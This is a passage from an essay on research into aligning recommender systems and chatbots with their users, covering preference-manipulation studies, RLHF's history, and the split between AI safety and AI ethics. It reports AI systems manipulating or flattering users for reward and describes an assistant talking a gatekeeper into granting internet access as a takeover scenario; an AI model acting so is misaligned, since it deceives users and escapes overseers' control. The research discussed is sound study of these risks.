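Vendrov and Nixon argued that companies had not already built better recommenders, even though these would be worth money, because the research was too hard and risky for any one company and a solution would also benefit its competitors. They compared this to AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition. Google did not invent or fund it, but invested heavily once it worked. On this view, aligned recommenders were inevitable, and outside researchers could only make them arrive sooner. Vendrov and Nixon's median guess was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years would make aligned recommenders arrive three years earlier. If the companies were already investing enough, the extra work would not speed them up.

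They regarded this as the most serious objection to their proposal from an effective altruist's point of view, and a reader pressed it in the comments. The reader argued that the subject had already received a huge amount of attention, so a newcomer would probably replace somebody just as aware of the problem. The reader said they would change their mind if a survey found that people in the industry were ignorant of the risks or too relaxed about them.

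Others doubted that awareness was the obstacle. One commenter thought that the algorithms already did what their creators intended, which was to maximise engagement, so the problem was political. In reply, someone pointed out that Twitter had publicly asked researchers for ways to measure the "health" of its conversations, and argued that most companies would optimise for a well-tested measure of value to users, even at some cost to short-term growth. But another reader remembered that ten years earlier Netflix had focused on how highly users rated its films, and had since moved to measures that served them less well. This is one customer's impression, but if it is right, Netflix dropped a fairly good measure of value to users.

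### How would anyone measure alignment with users?

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender commented that they did not know what it would mean for the system to be aligned. People certainly preferred Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. Without a measure of alignment, the engineer could not tell whether a change was progress.

Some readers suggested measurements. One proposed a minimal standard, that users should be better off because the recommender exists. This reader had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations and thought some systems would fail it. Another suggested surveying users about whether Netflix improved their lives, and checking whether the answers depended on how often they let the next episode play automatically.

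Another comment in this exchange explained why Netflix would find such measures awkward. Only a small fraction of its users rate anything, and people say they want uplifting documentaries but then watch crime shows. If Netflix recommended the documentaries and more people cancelled, it is unclear what the company should conclude. Netflix also earns money from subscriptions, so in theory it is misaligned with its users only if their spending is misaligned with their own interests.

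Researchers have since made progress on measurement. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, describes a study led by Ziv Epstein of MIT and Michael Bernstein of Stanford. They asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a browser extension to record two feeds for each person, one of unranked posts from accounts the person followed and one selected by the algorithm. An AI model then scored the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. The unranked posts tended to match people's stated values, but the algorithm shifted the mix away from those values and, on average, promoted values the user did not hold.

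Replies are a likely reason, because X's algorithm gives them a lot of weight. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they often replied in order to argue, so someone who keeps arguing with posts they dislike may get more of them. This study gives the engineer one possible measure, but an incomplete one, since a feed that never contradicted its user would have other faults.

### Rohin Shah's criticisms

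The most thorough criticism came from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field. Shah first examined the four links the post had given to support its claims that recommenders damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalised people. Two led to news articles, which Shah ignored on principle. The third led to a paper on what people believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the fourth to a paper about phones, though the effects it described could just as easily have come from email. Shah was unsure whether recommenders were a major problem.

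Shah continued that it is hard to know whether a change will do good or harm without a clear problem to fix. If a company trains its recommender on the considered judgements of thousands of unrepresentative users, the system might steer everybody away from "mindless fun", including the people who wanted some. If the company lets people search in ordinary language, they might use this to collect proof that their political opponents are terrible. Shah also saw no reason why altruists should do better than a company's own staff, unless the company's incentives differed significantly from the public good.

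Shah thought that anyone motivated by the problem of more advanced AI should do whatever seemed best for it, and did not expect that to be work on recommenders. Shah saw the core of alignment as AI that deliberately makes plans in unfamiliar situations, which recommenders do not do.

Vendrov conceded that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", and the post was updated in October 2021 to say so. He still expected some changes, including interfaces in ordinary language and training on users' considered judgements, to be hugely positive even if recommenders did no particular damage. He also argued that some recommenders did plan, since a growing minority used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Shah replied that most such systems were better understood as repeating what had worked before.

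Shah's advice to work on advanced AI directly is persuasive if preventing a catastrophe is the only goal, but it counts against studying almost any product, including chatbots. The alternative was to study users for their own sake, which required evidence of harm. That evidence was weak, partly because few people outside the companies had the data to look for it. The research was therefore hard to justify on either ground, although the products had existed for years.

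Nine months after Vendrov and Nixon, Lê Nguyên Hoang went further on the same forum in *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* (2020). He argued that aligning present-day AI should be the movement's top priority, whether or not one worried about advanced AI, because recommenders influence what people know about every other cause. For example, measles killed 140,000 people in 2018 although a vaccine exists. Preventing a tenth of these deaths through better recommendations about vaccination would have saved 14,000 lives. Hoang also thought that scientists, engineers and politicians would be easier to recruit with problems they could already see, and that the field would need their help later.

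A commenter replied that Hoang had shown the work to be plausibly worthwhile, but not better than alternatives such as well-known health measures in poor countries, which needed no AI. The measles figure does depend on an assumed 10%, as the earlier estimate depended on an assumed 1%. Hoang wrote that he had sometimes met "a sort of contempt for short-term agendas" within effective altruism. The prize for Vendrov and Nixon suggests not everyone shared this attitude.

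### Systems that gain by changing their users

Some researchers did take up the technical problem. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at predicting or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Designers usually want only the first, but scoring a recommender on accuracy rewards both.

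The same thing can happen with clicks. Imagine an app that shows ten videos every evening to someone who likes cookery. This person clicks on 4 out of 10 cookery videos and 2 out of 10 political rants. After five evenings of nothing but rants, however, they acquire a taste for them and click on 8 out of 10. Over 30 evenings:

- cookery earns 30 × 4 = 120 clicks
- rants earn 5 × 2 + 25 × 8 = 210 clicks

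A system that maximises only tonight's clicks will choose cookery, while one that maximises clicks over the month will choose rants. Judged by the user's original taste, the month of rants was worth only 30 × 2 = 60.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sighted systems are safe, using a simple game in which a program plays against its past self. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. A program that maximizes only its points in the present round should never cooperate, and the basic versions did not. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The programs now often cooperated, although the scoring had not changed, because this selection favored copies that gave up points now to gain more later. One standard learning method failed the test in three out of five runs even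 without the selection.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site on which every story made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top story came back less often. Selection between copies of the program made the site's predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The researchers tried to prevent this by rotating the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not on the news site. Because the researchers had built the drift into the site, the experiment shows that a training method can exploit such drift, but not whether real sites do.

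*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to detect unwanted changes in users' tastes before a company deploys a new recommender. The method first trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how tastes change. It then simulates the same users with the new recommender and compares their simulated tastes with two baselines that seem safe: the tastes users had at the start, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

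They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards those the feed could most easily satisfy. The figures below show the total value of the items these users chose, judged by three different sets of tastes.

| Recommender | Users' tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
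| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column measures what companies call engagement. The long-term system scored highest on it, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial tastes. The penalised system was designed to maximise the sum of all three columns. In the cookery example, if random videos would not have changed the user's taste, rants would score 210 + 60 + 60 = 330 and cookery 120 + 120 + 120 = 360, so the penalised system would choose cookery.

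The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-term system. A company that earns money from engagement would need a strong reason to accept that loss, which counts against the idea that companies will fix such problems on their own.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed the simulation so that a long-term system would benefit from manipulation, and that nobody had yet measured how often real recommenders manipulate users. The baselines are also crude. If a recommender led someone to love jazz, the method would count this against the system because the person's tastes had moved away from their initial ones. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings could have the same incentive to manipulate them, and researchers later tested this.

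### What companies had already tried

Vendrov and Nixon later wrote *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) with three others, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who also worked on Carroll's study. The paper collected cases in which companies had changed a recommender to serve some human value. Usually, a company noticed a problem, trained a model on human-labelled examples to detect it, and adjusted the rankings. For example, early recommenders rewarded clickbait headlines because they counted clicks. Yahoo and Facebook began to count how long people stayed on a page, and Facebook and others later trained models to recognise clickbait directly.

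Stray and colleagues thought that companies fixed problems too reactively, one at a time and often only once the problems were widespread. This approach also favoured problems that designers and their friends noticed. A fix could even create a problem that was harder to measure. For example, optimising for time spent in the app instead of clicks reduces clickbait but may increase addiction. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed several of its systems to favour "meaningful social interactions", as a stand-in for wellbeing, but by 2021 it had published nothing about whether this had made anyone better off.

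Stray and colleagues took the idea that a system should learn values from the people it affects from alignment research. They suggested measuring users' welfare better, giving users more say in a system's design, building interfaces through which the system could keep learning what users value, and giving more weight to users' considered judgements. One way to do the last was to show people a summary of their past month and ask how well it matched their goals.

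According to a footnote, earlier versions of the paper left out two authors' names, Vendrov and Nixon, "by determination of their employer". The employer's reasons are not public, so this is only a hint that commercial interests discouraged such research. It does show that an employer could affect who was publicly named as working on the subject.

These papers came from a small circle. Carroll and colleagues, funded by the US Navy's research office, thank both Krueger and Stray for discussions. A larger group soon formed around the subject, but it was not mainly an alignment group. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) lists journalism, law, psychology, political science and AI alignment among its authors' fields.

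### Later evidence of harm from feeds

The evidence has improved since Shah's criticism but is still mixed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, contrasts two experiments on political opinions. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for three months. This altered what people saw but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found that the algorithm increased engagement and shifted some political opinions. Clementson concludes that the effects vary with the platform, the population and the moment.

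There is better evidence of what teenagers see online than of how it affects them. *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that roughly a third of secondary school pupils in England had seen self-harm material online during the previous month. The majority were not searching for it, and it typically appeared in their feeds. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) reports that when Australia banned under-16s from social media, there was no clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents.

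Both findings could be true if the harm falls on a minority. Suppose that feeds make no difference to 98 teenagers out of 100 and reduce the wellbeing of the other two by 20%. Those two would be seriously harmed, but the average loss would be only 0.4%, which is less than half of Vendrov and Nixon's 1% and which a survey could easily miss. None of these studies measures the 1%, so the estimate is about as uncertain as it was in 2019.

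Clementson also argues that experiments on individual users miss part of the effect. People who write posts learn from the ranking what will spread, and this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. A participant given a chronological feed instead of a ranked one still sees posts written to suit the algorithm. If these posts make both groups angrier by the same amount, comparing the groups will show no difference.

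## Training from human feedback: alignment research or product work?

Alignment researchers mostly left news feeds to others, but several helped to build the chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled up RLHF because they wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Five years later, OpenAI used it to turn a program that predicts text into an assistant it could sell. So some of the field's best-known people were working on how a product behaved towards its users before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But they mostly measured whether people preferred its answers, and some of their colleagues doubted that safety researchers should be doing this work.

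### How the method works

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next word of a text. If someone types a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, as an exam paper would. RLHF changes this in three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and paid raters pick the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict what people will prefer, and gives every answer a score.
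3. The developers train the first model by reinforcement learning to write answers with high scores.

The reward model saves labour, because the third step needs far more judgements than people could supply. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned comparisons into scores with a formula that later work on chatbots kept:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

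Suppose that raters read replies to business plans and prefer praise to criticism in three cases out of four. The formula then gives praise a score about 1.1 points higher. But a model that maximises its score will praise every plan, rather than three plans in four, so a moderate taste among the raters can become a fixed habit of the assistant. (Developers usually limit how far this training can move the model, which softens the effect.)

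Training from human feedback suits safety researchers and companies equally well, because the score can represent anything that raters can recognise. The result therefore depends heavily on what the developers tell the raters to look for and how much the raters can see.

### What each team wanted it for

The 2017 experiments involved video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and usually chose between them within five seconds. After about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip, although it was unclear how to write a reward for one by hand. Christiano and colleagues discussed the safety purpose in only a few sentences. They explained that when designers write a simple reward, the machine often earns it without doing what they wanted, and that this difficulty lay behind the worries of Bostrom, Russell, and Amodei's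 group. They wrote that communicating people's actual goals to machines would be a significant step towards addressing those worries.

Four years later, researchers at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, proposed studying alignment in a general-purpose AI assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that the field once had a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because no general-purpose, highly capable AI existed to study, but that large language models had removed it. People can ask an assistant anything, so it can fail in many ways, and researchers can compare their methods on one system. They argued that success would reduce the harm existing models did, while repeated failure would show researchers which problems were hardest and give them a persuasive argument for more caution in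 building larger models. This is fairly direct evidence that a lack of products had held research back, at least for this group.

Askell and colleagues wanted the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Their main text describes helpfulness as a clear attempt at the task, made as concisely and efficiently as possible, although the assistant should also redirect ill-informed requests. An appendix defines it as always trying to act in people's best interests. If our would-be restaurateur asks for help with a loan application, writing a polished one quickly satisfies the first description but may not satisfy the second. The appendix also notes that an honest answer can hurt someone's feelings, and leaves open whether an assistant should serve people's preferences, the preferences they would have under better conditions, or their wellbeing.

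The researchers used a simpler standard for their training data. They first trained reward models on votes from public websites, including 1.1 million pairs of Reddit discussions in which the final comment with more upvotes counted as better. One of the boards they selected was for relationship advice. Most voters there are onlookers, who may enjoy a sharp reply and will probably never hear how the relationship went.

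OpenAI then applied RLHF to customers' requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, the company's large language model, with the help of about 40 contractors and named the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred it to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of the original's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training the full-sized version took under 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction on an MIT Media Lab alumni site, pointed out that people who cared only about capabilities should be interested too.

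Ouyang and colleagues still presented InstructGPT as alignment research. They accepted that it did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but it let them test what worked on real requests. Several proposals for aligning superhuman AI, such as debate, also relied on RLHF as a component. They also wanted to show that alignment could be achieved with little loss in performance. Companies may not adopt a safety technique that makes a system much worse at its job, a loss known as an alignment tax. On this view, commercial appeal is part of the case for a safety technique. By the same reasoning, companies may not adopt techniques that protect users but hurt the business. Carroll's penalty on manipulative recommenders reduced simulated engagement by about 30%, which would be a very large alignment tax.

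The InstructGPT team openly discussed whose preferences the model followed. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time and followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The researchers also noted that a business using the model might want to maximise the time people spent on its platform, which those people may not want. Raters could not see where an answer would appear, so they could not tell when this conflict arose. One of the team's example requests was for ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for a career, and raters could not know which list of ideas would actually help the person asking.

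A small fault in InstructGPT shows how closely a model can pick up its raters' preferences. The model often hedged on simple questions, giving several possible answers when one was fairly clear. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward modesty about what the model knew.

### An early description of manipulation

A year before InstructGPT, a DeepMind team described how a text assistant might manipulate its user. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) observed in *Alignment of Language Agents* that alignment researchers usually imagined a machine acting in the physical world on someone's behalf, and had paid comparatively little attention to systems that only produce text. They thought this was perhaps because of the view, found in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that such systems could do little serious harm. They disagreed with that view. Geoffrey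 Irving, who had called for social scientists in 2019, was a co-author.

Their examples of manipulation would be familiar to anyone who has read about troubling chatbot conversations. The system might charm people with compliments, make them feel guilty, lead them to doubt their own judgement so that they rely on its advice, or threaten to stop talking to them. Kenton and colleagues called a system's communication manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of these reasons:

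- the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation
- the person acquired a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion
- the system put the person under pressure by imposing a cost for refusing

The system does not need to intend anything. "Benefit" can mean a higher reward under the objective its developers gave it, which they can look up. This makes the definition much easier to apply to a machine than to a person. The definition is also very broad, as the team admitted, and could cover a joke or a frightening health warning.

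The restaurant case fits the definition. The user reads the praise, believes something false about the business plan, and gives the chatbot a high rating, which counts as a benefit if the company trains on ratings. The lease is irrelevant, because the chatbot would have been just as manipulative if the user had rated the answer and then forgotten about restaurants. The definition therefore helps a developer find a bad incentive, but is little help in judging how much damage the incentive does. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that has no such incentive but that someone comes to depend on.

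The DeepMind team worried most about systems that manipulate people into giving them better feedback, as in the restaurant case, and systems that talk a human gatekeeper into giving them internet access or control of machinery, as in a takeover scenario. They wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to measure or reduce manipulation by language agents specifically, and called for more work on it. They suggested that someone other than the user might judge the conversations, since a manipulated user could not judge them reliably. Their paper listed undue trust in a system that sounds human as an important issue outside its scope.

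The call seems to have had little immediate effect. Ouyang and colleagues cited the paper three times, but summarised the problems it described as harmful content and the gaming of badly specified objectives, leaving out deception and manipulation. Their main safety results concern truthfulness, toxic language and bias, for which other researchers had already published tests, so difficulty of measurement probably played a part. As late as 2024, a survey, *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, repeated that misspecified training can lead to manipulative language, but described the work as an indirect contribution to understanding alignment, though one survey is weak evidence about a whole field. Iason Gabriel, another co-author of the earlier paper, went on to lead the 2024 study *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*.

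### The dispute of January 2023

ChatGPT made RLHF famous, and about two months after its release some safety researchers were asking whether they should regret developing the method. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, responded on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defended his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

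Christiano had never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and an AI system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in how it would eventually fail. Once the simple version worked, others could study its failures and build on it with better methods. He also said that progress on RLHF is not the same as progress on alignment, so a researcher who improves the method still needs an argument that the improvement addresses an important failure.

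Oliver Habryka, who runs the team behind the forum, thought the cost had been much larger than Christiano allowed. In Habryka's view, RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He put its effect at around $10 billion of additional investment in AI. The two men eventually got closer on the money than on what it meant:

| | Habryka | Christiano |
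|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Probably agreed, as 2–5% of a year's total |
| How much sooner advanced AI arrives | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| Importance of RLHF to ChatGPT's impact | At least half | Modest; training on good example conversations would have done about as well |

Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general intelligence. Multiplying Christiano's guess by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which helps explain his higher estimate of 8 to 16 weeks.

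These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF accounts for half the effect, Habryka's estimate for RLHF alone would be 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's would be a small part of his 1 to 4 weeks, and he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had shortened timelines by a few days.

The commenters had little evidence on how much RLHF had mattered. One thought ChatGPT excited people mainly because it was free and had a convenient chat window. Another had tried an earlier model, trained without full RLHF, and found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved so badly that Habryka considered it commercially unviable. He took this as support for his view because an outside commentator had guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Others blamed poor training data.

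One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little and do more to prevent bad ones. That would be very valuable to a company, because a few screenshots of alarming answers can ruin a product launch, but flattery is unlikely to produce such screenshots.

### Suspect, or redundant

A safety researcher who followed this exchange could easily have concluded that other people should work on assistants. If Habryka was right, improving an assistant hastened dangerous AI, and a researcher worried about takeover should avoid that work. This reason for avoiding products is separate from low stakes or missing data. If Christiano was right that companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later, the early work had been useful, but there was less point in refining the method further. They measured the effects in dollars and weeks, and hardly discussed whether ChatGPT was good for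 its users.

It is hard to know how many researchers changed their plans because of such arguments, but Habryka wrote that he had been telling people for two years that RLHF removed obstacles to selling AI.

Christiano replied that researchers can argue about how RLHF will fail, but "you can learn more by building the system and studying it". He thought the safety community was putting too much weight on weak arguments, and that it would end up with no engineering experience if it avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful. The excessive hedging in InstructGPT is a minor example of learning by building, since the researchers saw the effect of their instructions only after training the model on them.

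This reply is partly convincing, but what people learn from a deployed system depends on what they record. OpenAI recorded which answers raters preferred. To learn whether people made better decisions after using the same product, it would have had to contact them later. Christiano's own list of promising research included work on obvious untruths and on questions that human judges cannot easily answer, but it did not mention how an assistant affects its user over time.

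Some of the disagreement arose because people used "RLHF" to mean two things. Following a researcher known as Davidad, *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post on the EA Forum, distinguishes using RLHF narrowly, as in ChatGPT, from using it as one component of something larger. On this view, the first is not sufficient for alignment, but the second may still be useful. Habryka objected mostly to the effects of the narrow use, while Christiano defended RLHF largely for what others could build from it.

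### Criticism from outside

Jessica Dai raised a similar suspicion in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023), arguing that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". OpenAI and Anthropic sold tools to customers, and Dai compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to focus groups, calling it almost exactly what one would design to make those tools sell better. In Dai's view, intent alignment, Christiano's idea that an AI should try to do what its operator wants, was also convenient for companies, because a customer's wishes are a much easier target than society's conflicting values.

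Dai also thought that RLHF teaches a chatbot to sound good without making it good. When asked to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both produced a shy and diligent "Mei". The training had removed racial slurs, but apparently not the stereotype. Dai accepted that alignment researchers were sincere and did not want anyone to stop doing the research, but complained that its main lines happened to be so well suited to building products.

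Dai and Habryka agreed that RLHF was commercially valuable but drew nearly opposite conclusions. Habryka wanted safety researchers to avoid speeding up AI. Dai thought that talk of extinction advertised AI as powerful enough to trust with important decisions, and preferred to study how algorithms already affected decisions in courts and hospitals. Dai wrote that every extinction scenario requires people to hand over responsibility first, including for decisions about their own lives. This is close to the subject of user autonomy, but the detailed examples in Dai's essay are about institutions.

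The criticism is fair about incentives, but something that helps sell a product can still be useful for safety, as brakes are in cars. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, another EA Forum post, notes that researchers in safety, ethics and human-computer interaction had all been demonstrating problems with the method for years. The fields were less cleanly divided over RLHF than either critic's account might suggest.

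### Pleasing users and protecting them

Both sides treated "improving an assistant" as one kind of work, although changes that please users do not always protect them. A company could stop its chatbot from inventing facts, which would do both. It could make the chatbot warmer about people's business plans, which they would like but which might lead them to lose their savings. Or it could have the chatbot point out that most of the revenue in a plan depends on customers the business does not have yet. This would protect users, but some of them would give the chatbot a lower rating.

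The objections from 2023 apply to the first two changes, which a company will make without outside help and which may bring in money that speeds up AI. Neither objection applies much to the third change. It lowers ratings, so a company has little reason to make it, and it will not attract many investors. Research on protecting users from what they enjoy was therefore neither redundant nor likely to speed up AI. If safety researchers had separated it from other work on assistants, they should have found it more attractive than most of that work. Its weakness was that companies might decline to use the results because of the alignment tax.

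OpenAI's 2022 version of RLHF accidentally gave users a little protection. The raters were contractors with no stake in the users' plans, so praise for those plans may not have affected them much. They were roughly the separate judge that the DeepMind team had suggested. A company loses this protection when it trains on its users' own ratings. Even a detached rater sees only the conversation and may reward a warm tone because it seems polite. Researchers later found that RLHF can make models tell people what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy.

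### The argument by 2026

Nobody can check either estimate of how many weeks were lost because of ChatGPT, since we can't observe what would have happened without it. Christiano's prediction that companies would train on human feedback whatever safety researchers did has held up well, though the companies had by then seen the method work. Habryka's fear of a race has also held up. But several large companies are now competing, so one safety researcher who makes an assistant slightly better can hardly affect the pace any more. The argument for staying away from products is therefore much weaker than in 2020, when few organisations were training such models.

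The division between systems that talk and systems that act has also faded, since assistants now write and run software, use websites and carry out tasks lasting hours. Dai's description of this training as a surface-level fix for chatbots looks too narrow, because developers use similar training to shape what these systems do. The warning about appearances holds up better, and safety researchers have made it too. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, a later forum post, attacks the belief that a model taking actions people like shows that it shares their values.

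The training has also changed. By 2023, as Dai described, Anthropic was using an AI model instead of people to compare many of the answers, based on written principles. Developers also reward models for results that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that runs. Human taste therefore matters less in mathematics and programming, though a computer can't check advice such as whether someone should open a restaurant.

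## How AI safety and AI ethics became separate research communities

Dai and Habryka both distrusted the work that led to ChatGPT, but they worried about different dangers. Habryka belongs to the safety community, the researchers and funders who worry mainly about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Dai's interest in courts and hospitals is typical of the ethics community, which studies fairness, accountability and the harm that deployed AI systems already do. A division of labour between the two communities might explain why neither paid much attention to the users of AI assistants.

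### Where the two communities came from

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned such fears into tasks for engineers. Andrus and colleagues noted that the field still had no conference of its own in 2021. Safety researchers met at workshops attached to the major machine-learning conferences and at talks in laboratories such as OpenAI, and much of their debate took place on web forums.

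AI ethics began with systems already in use. Researchers in data mining had worried about bias since the 2000s, and it got more attention after ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported racial inequalities in software that American courts used when deciding whom to hold before trial. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency grew into the conference now called FAccT, which started in 2018. A second ethics conference, AIES, started the same year. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the safety work, while foundations such as Ford and MacArthur supported research on present harms.

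The communities still met at the large machine-learning conferences. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. About two thirds of the ethics papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language technology, as did nearly all the safety papers. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences.

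The two communities also had different victims in mind. When a court uses biased software, the user is the court, but the defendant is the one who goes to jail. Similarly, a landlord uses the software that rejects a tenant. An AI takeover would harm everyone, whether or not they had ever used AI. The would-be restaurateur, by contrast, is the chatbot's customer and is satisfied with it until the money runs out.

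### What each thought the other got wrong

Many ethics researchers thought talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. An article in Scientific American called wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography the real threat. Bender, a linguist who became one of the best-known critics of AI hype, told the US Congress that extinction scenarios were a distraction. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It assumes that talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to a speculative catastrophe leaves less for people who are being harmed now.

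In a 2023 interview that Silva and Oduro quote, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute gave the usual safety reply, that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but funders cannot use it to decide how to divide the next grant. It also does not follow that research on AI takeover loses out when a psychologist studies dependence on chatbots, since that psychologist might have had little to contribute to it.

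Silva and Oduro's counts give little support to the distraction argument as a claim about research output. Ethics kept a fairly steady 5–7% of accepted papers while safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, though the counts cannot rule out that ethics would have grown faster without competition from safety. The argument may be more accurate about politicians and journalists, whose attention is harder to expand than a conference programme.

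Some engineers argued that calls for justice or inclusion may be right but do not tell someone who trains a model what to change. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. But the ethics community had produced precise definitions of fairness, although these can conflict. Suppose 100 people from the north of a city and 100 from the south apply for loans, and 60 of the northerners and 30 of the southerners would repay. A perfectly accurate system lends only to those who would repay, so it makes no errors about either group but accepts northerners twice as often. To accept 45 from each group, it must turn down 15 northerners who would repay and lend to 15 southerners who would not.

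Engineers can build either system, but they cannot use mathematics to decide which one to build. The scoping argument is therefore too harsh a criticism of fairness research, which at least made that choice explicit. The argument would have been a more serious obstacle to research on user autonomy, because neither community had an agreed formula for whether a decision was still the user's own.

### The pause letter of March 2023

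In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter asked whether society should let machines spread propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or become minds that might one day replace humans. The first paper it cited came from the ethics community. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues criticised the rush to build ever larger language models.

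Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March. They objected to the letter citing their work in its support, although they agreed with several of its recommendations. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, these included watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, which they had proposed two years earlier. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good ideas. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, was published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. In it, they blamed the harms of AI on the people and companies that deploy it, and called for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

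One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million according to PC Gamer, and Elon Musk had signed the letter. These ties are a reason for suspicion, but they do not show that the letter was wrong about the risks.

The two texts were closer on policy than their tone suggests. The letter also called for auditing, liability when AI causes harm, and regulators with real powers. The two sides disagreed largely about who was in charge. The letter described laboratories racing to build "powerful digital minds" that nobody could control, and its critics thought this language excused the builders from responsibility.

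Both texts touched on users. The letter called on developers to make their systems "trustworthy, and loyal", but did not explain whom a chatbot should be loyal to when its maker and its user want different things. In the reply, the four went further and argued that exaggerating what AI can do, and describing it as if it were a person, "lures people into uncritically trusting the outputs of systems like ChatGPT" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). Their 2021 paper had already called work on imitating human behaviour a "bright line" because believable imitations of people could do extreme harm (quoted in Willison, 2023).

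So the ethics community had raised a question relevant to AI products before ChatGPT existed. Its diagnosis explains part of the restaurant case, since the user may have believed that someone who understood restaurants was judging the plan. But a person can know that a chatbot is software and still enjoy its praise, and less hype would not help that person much.

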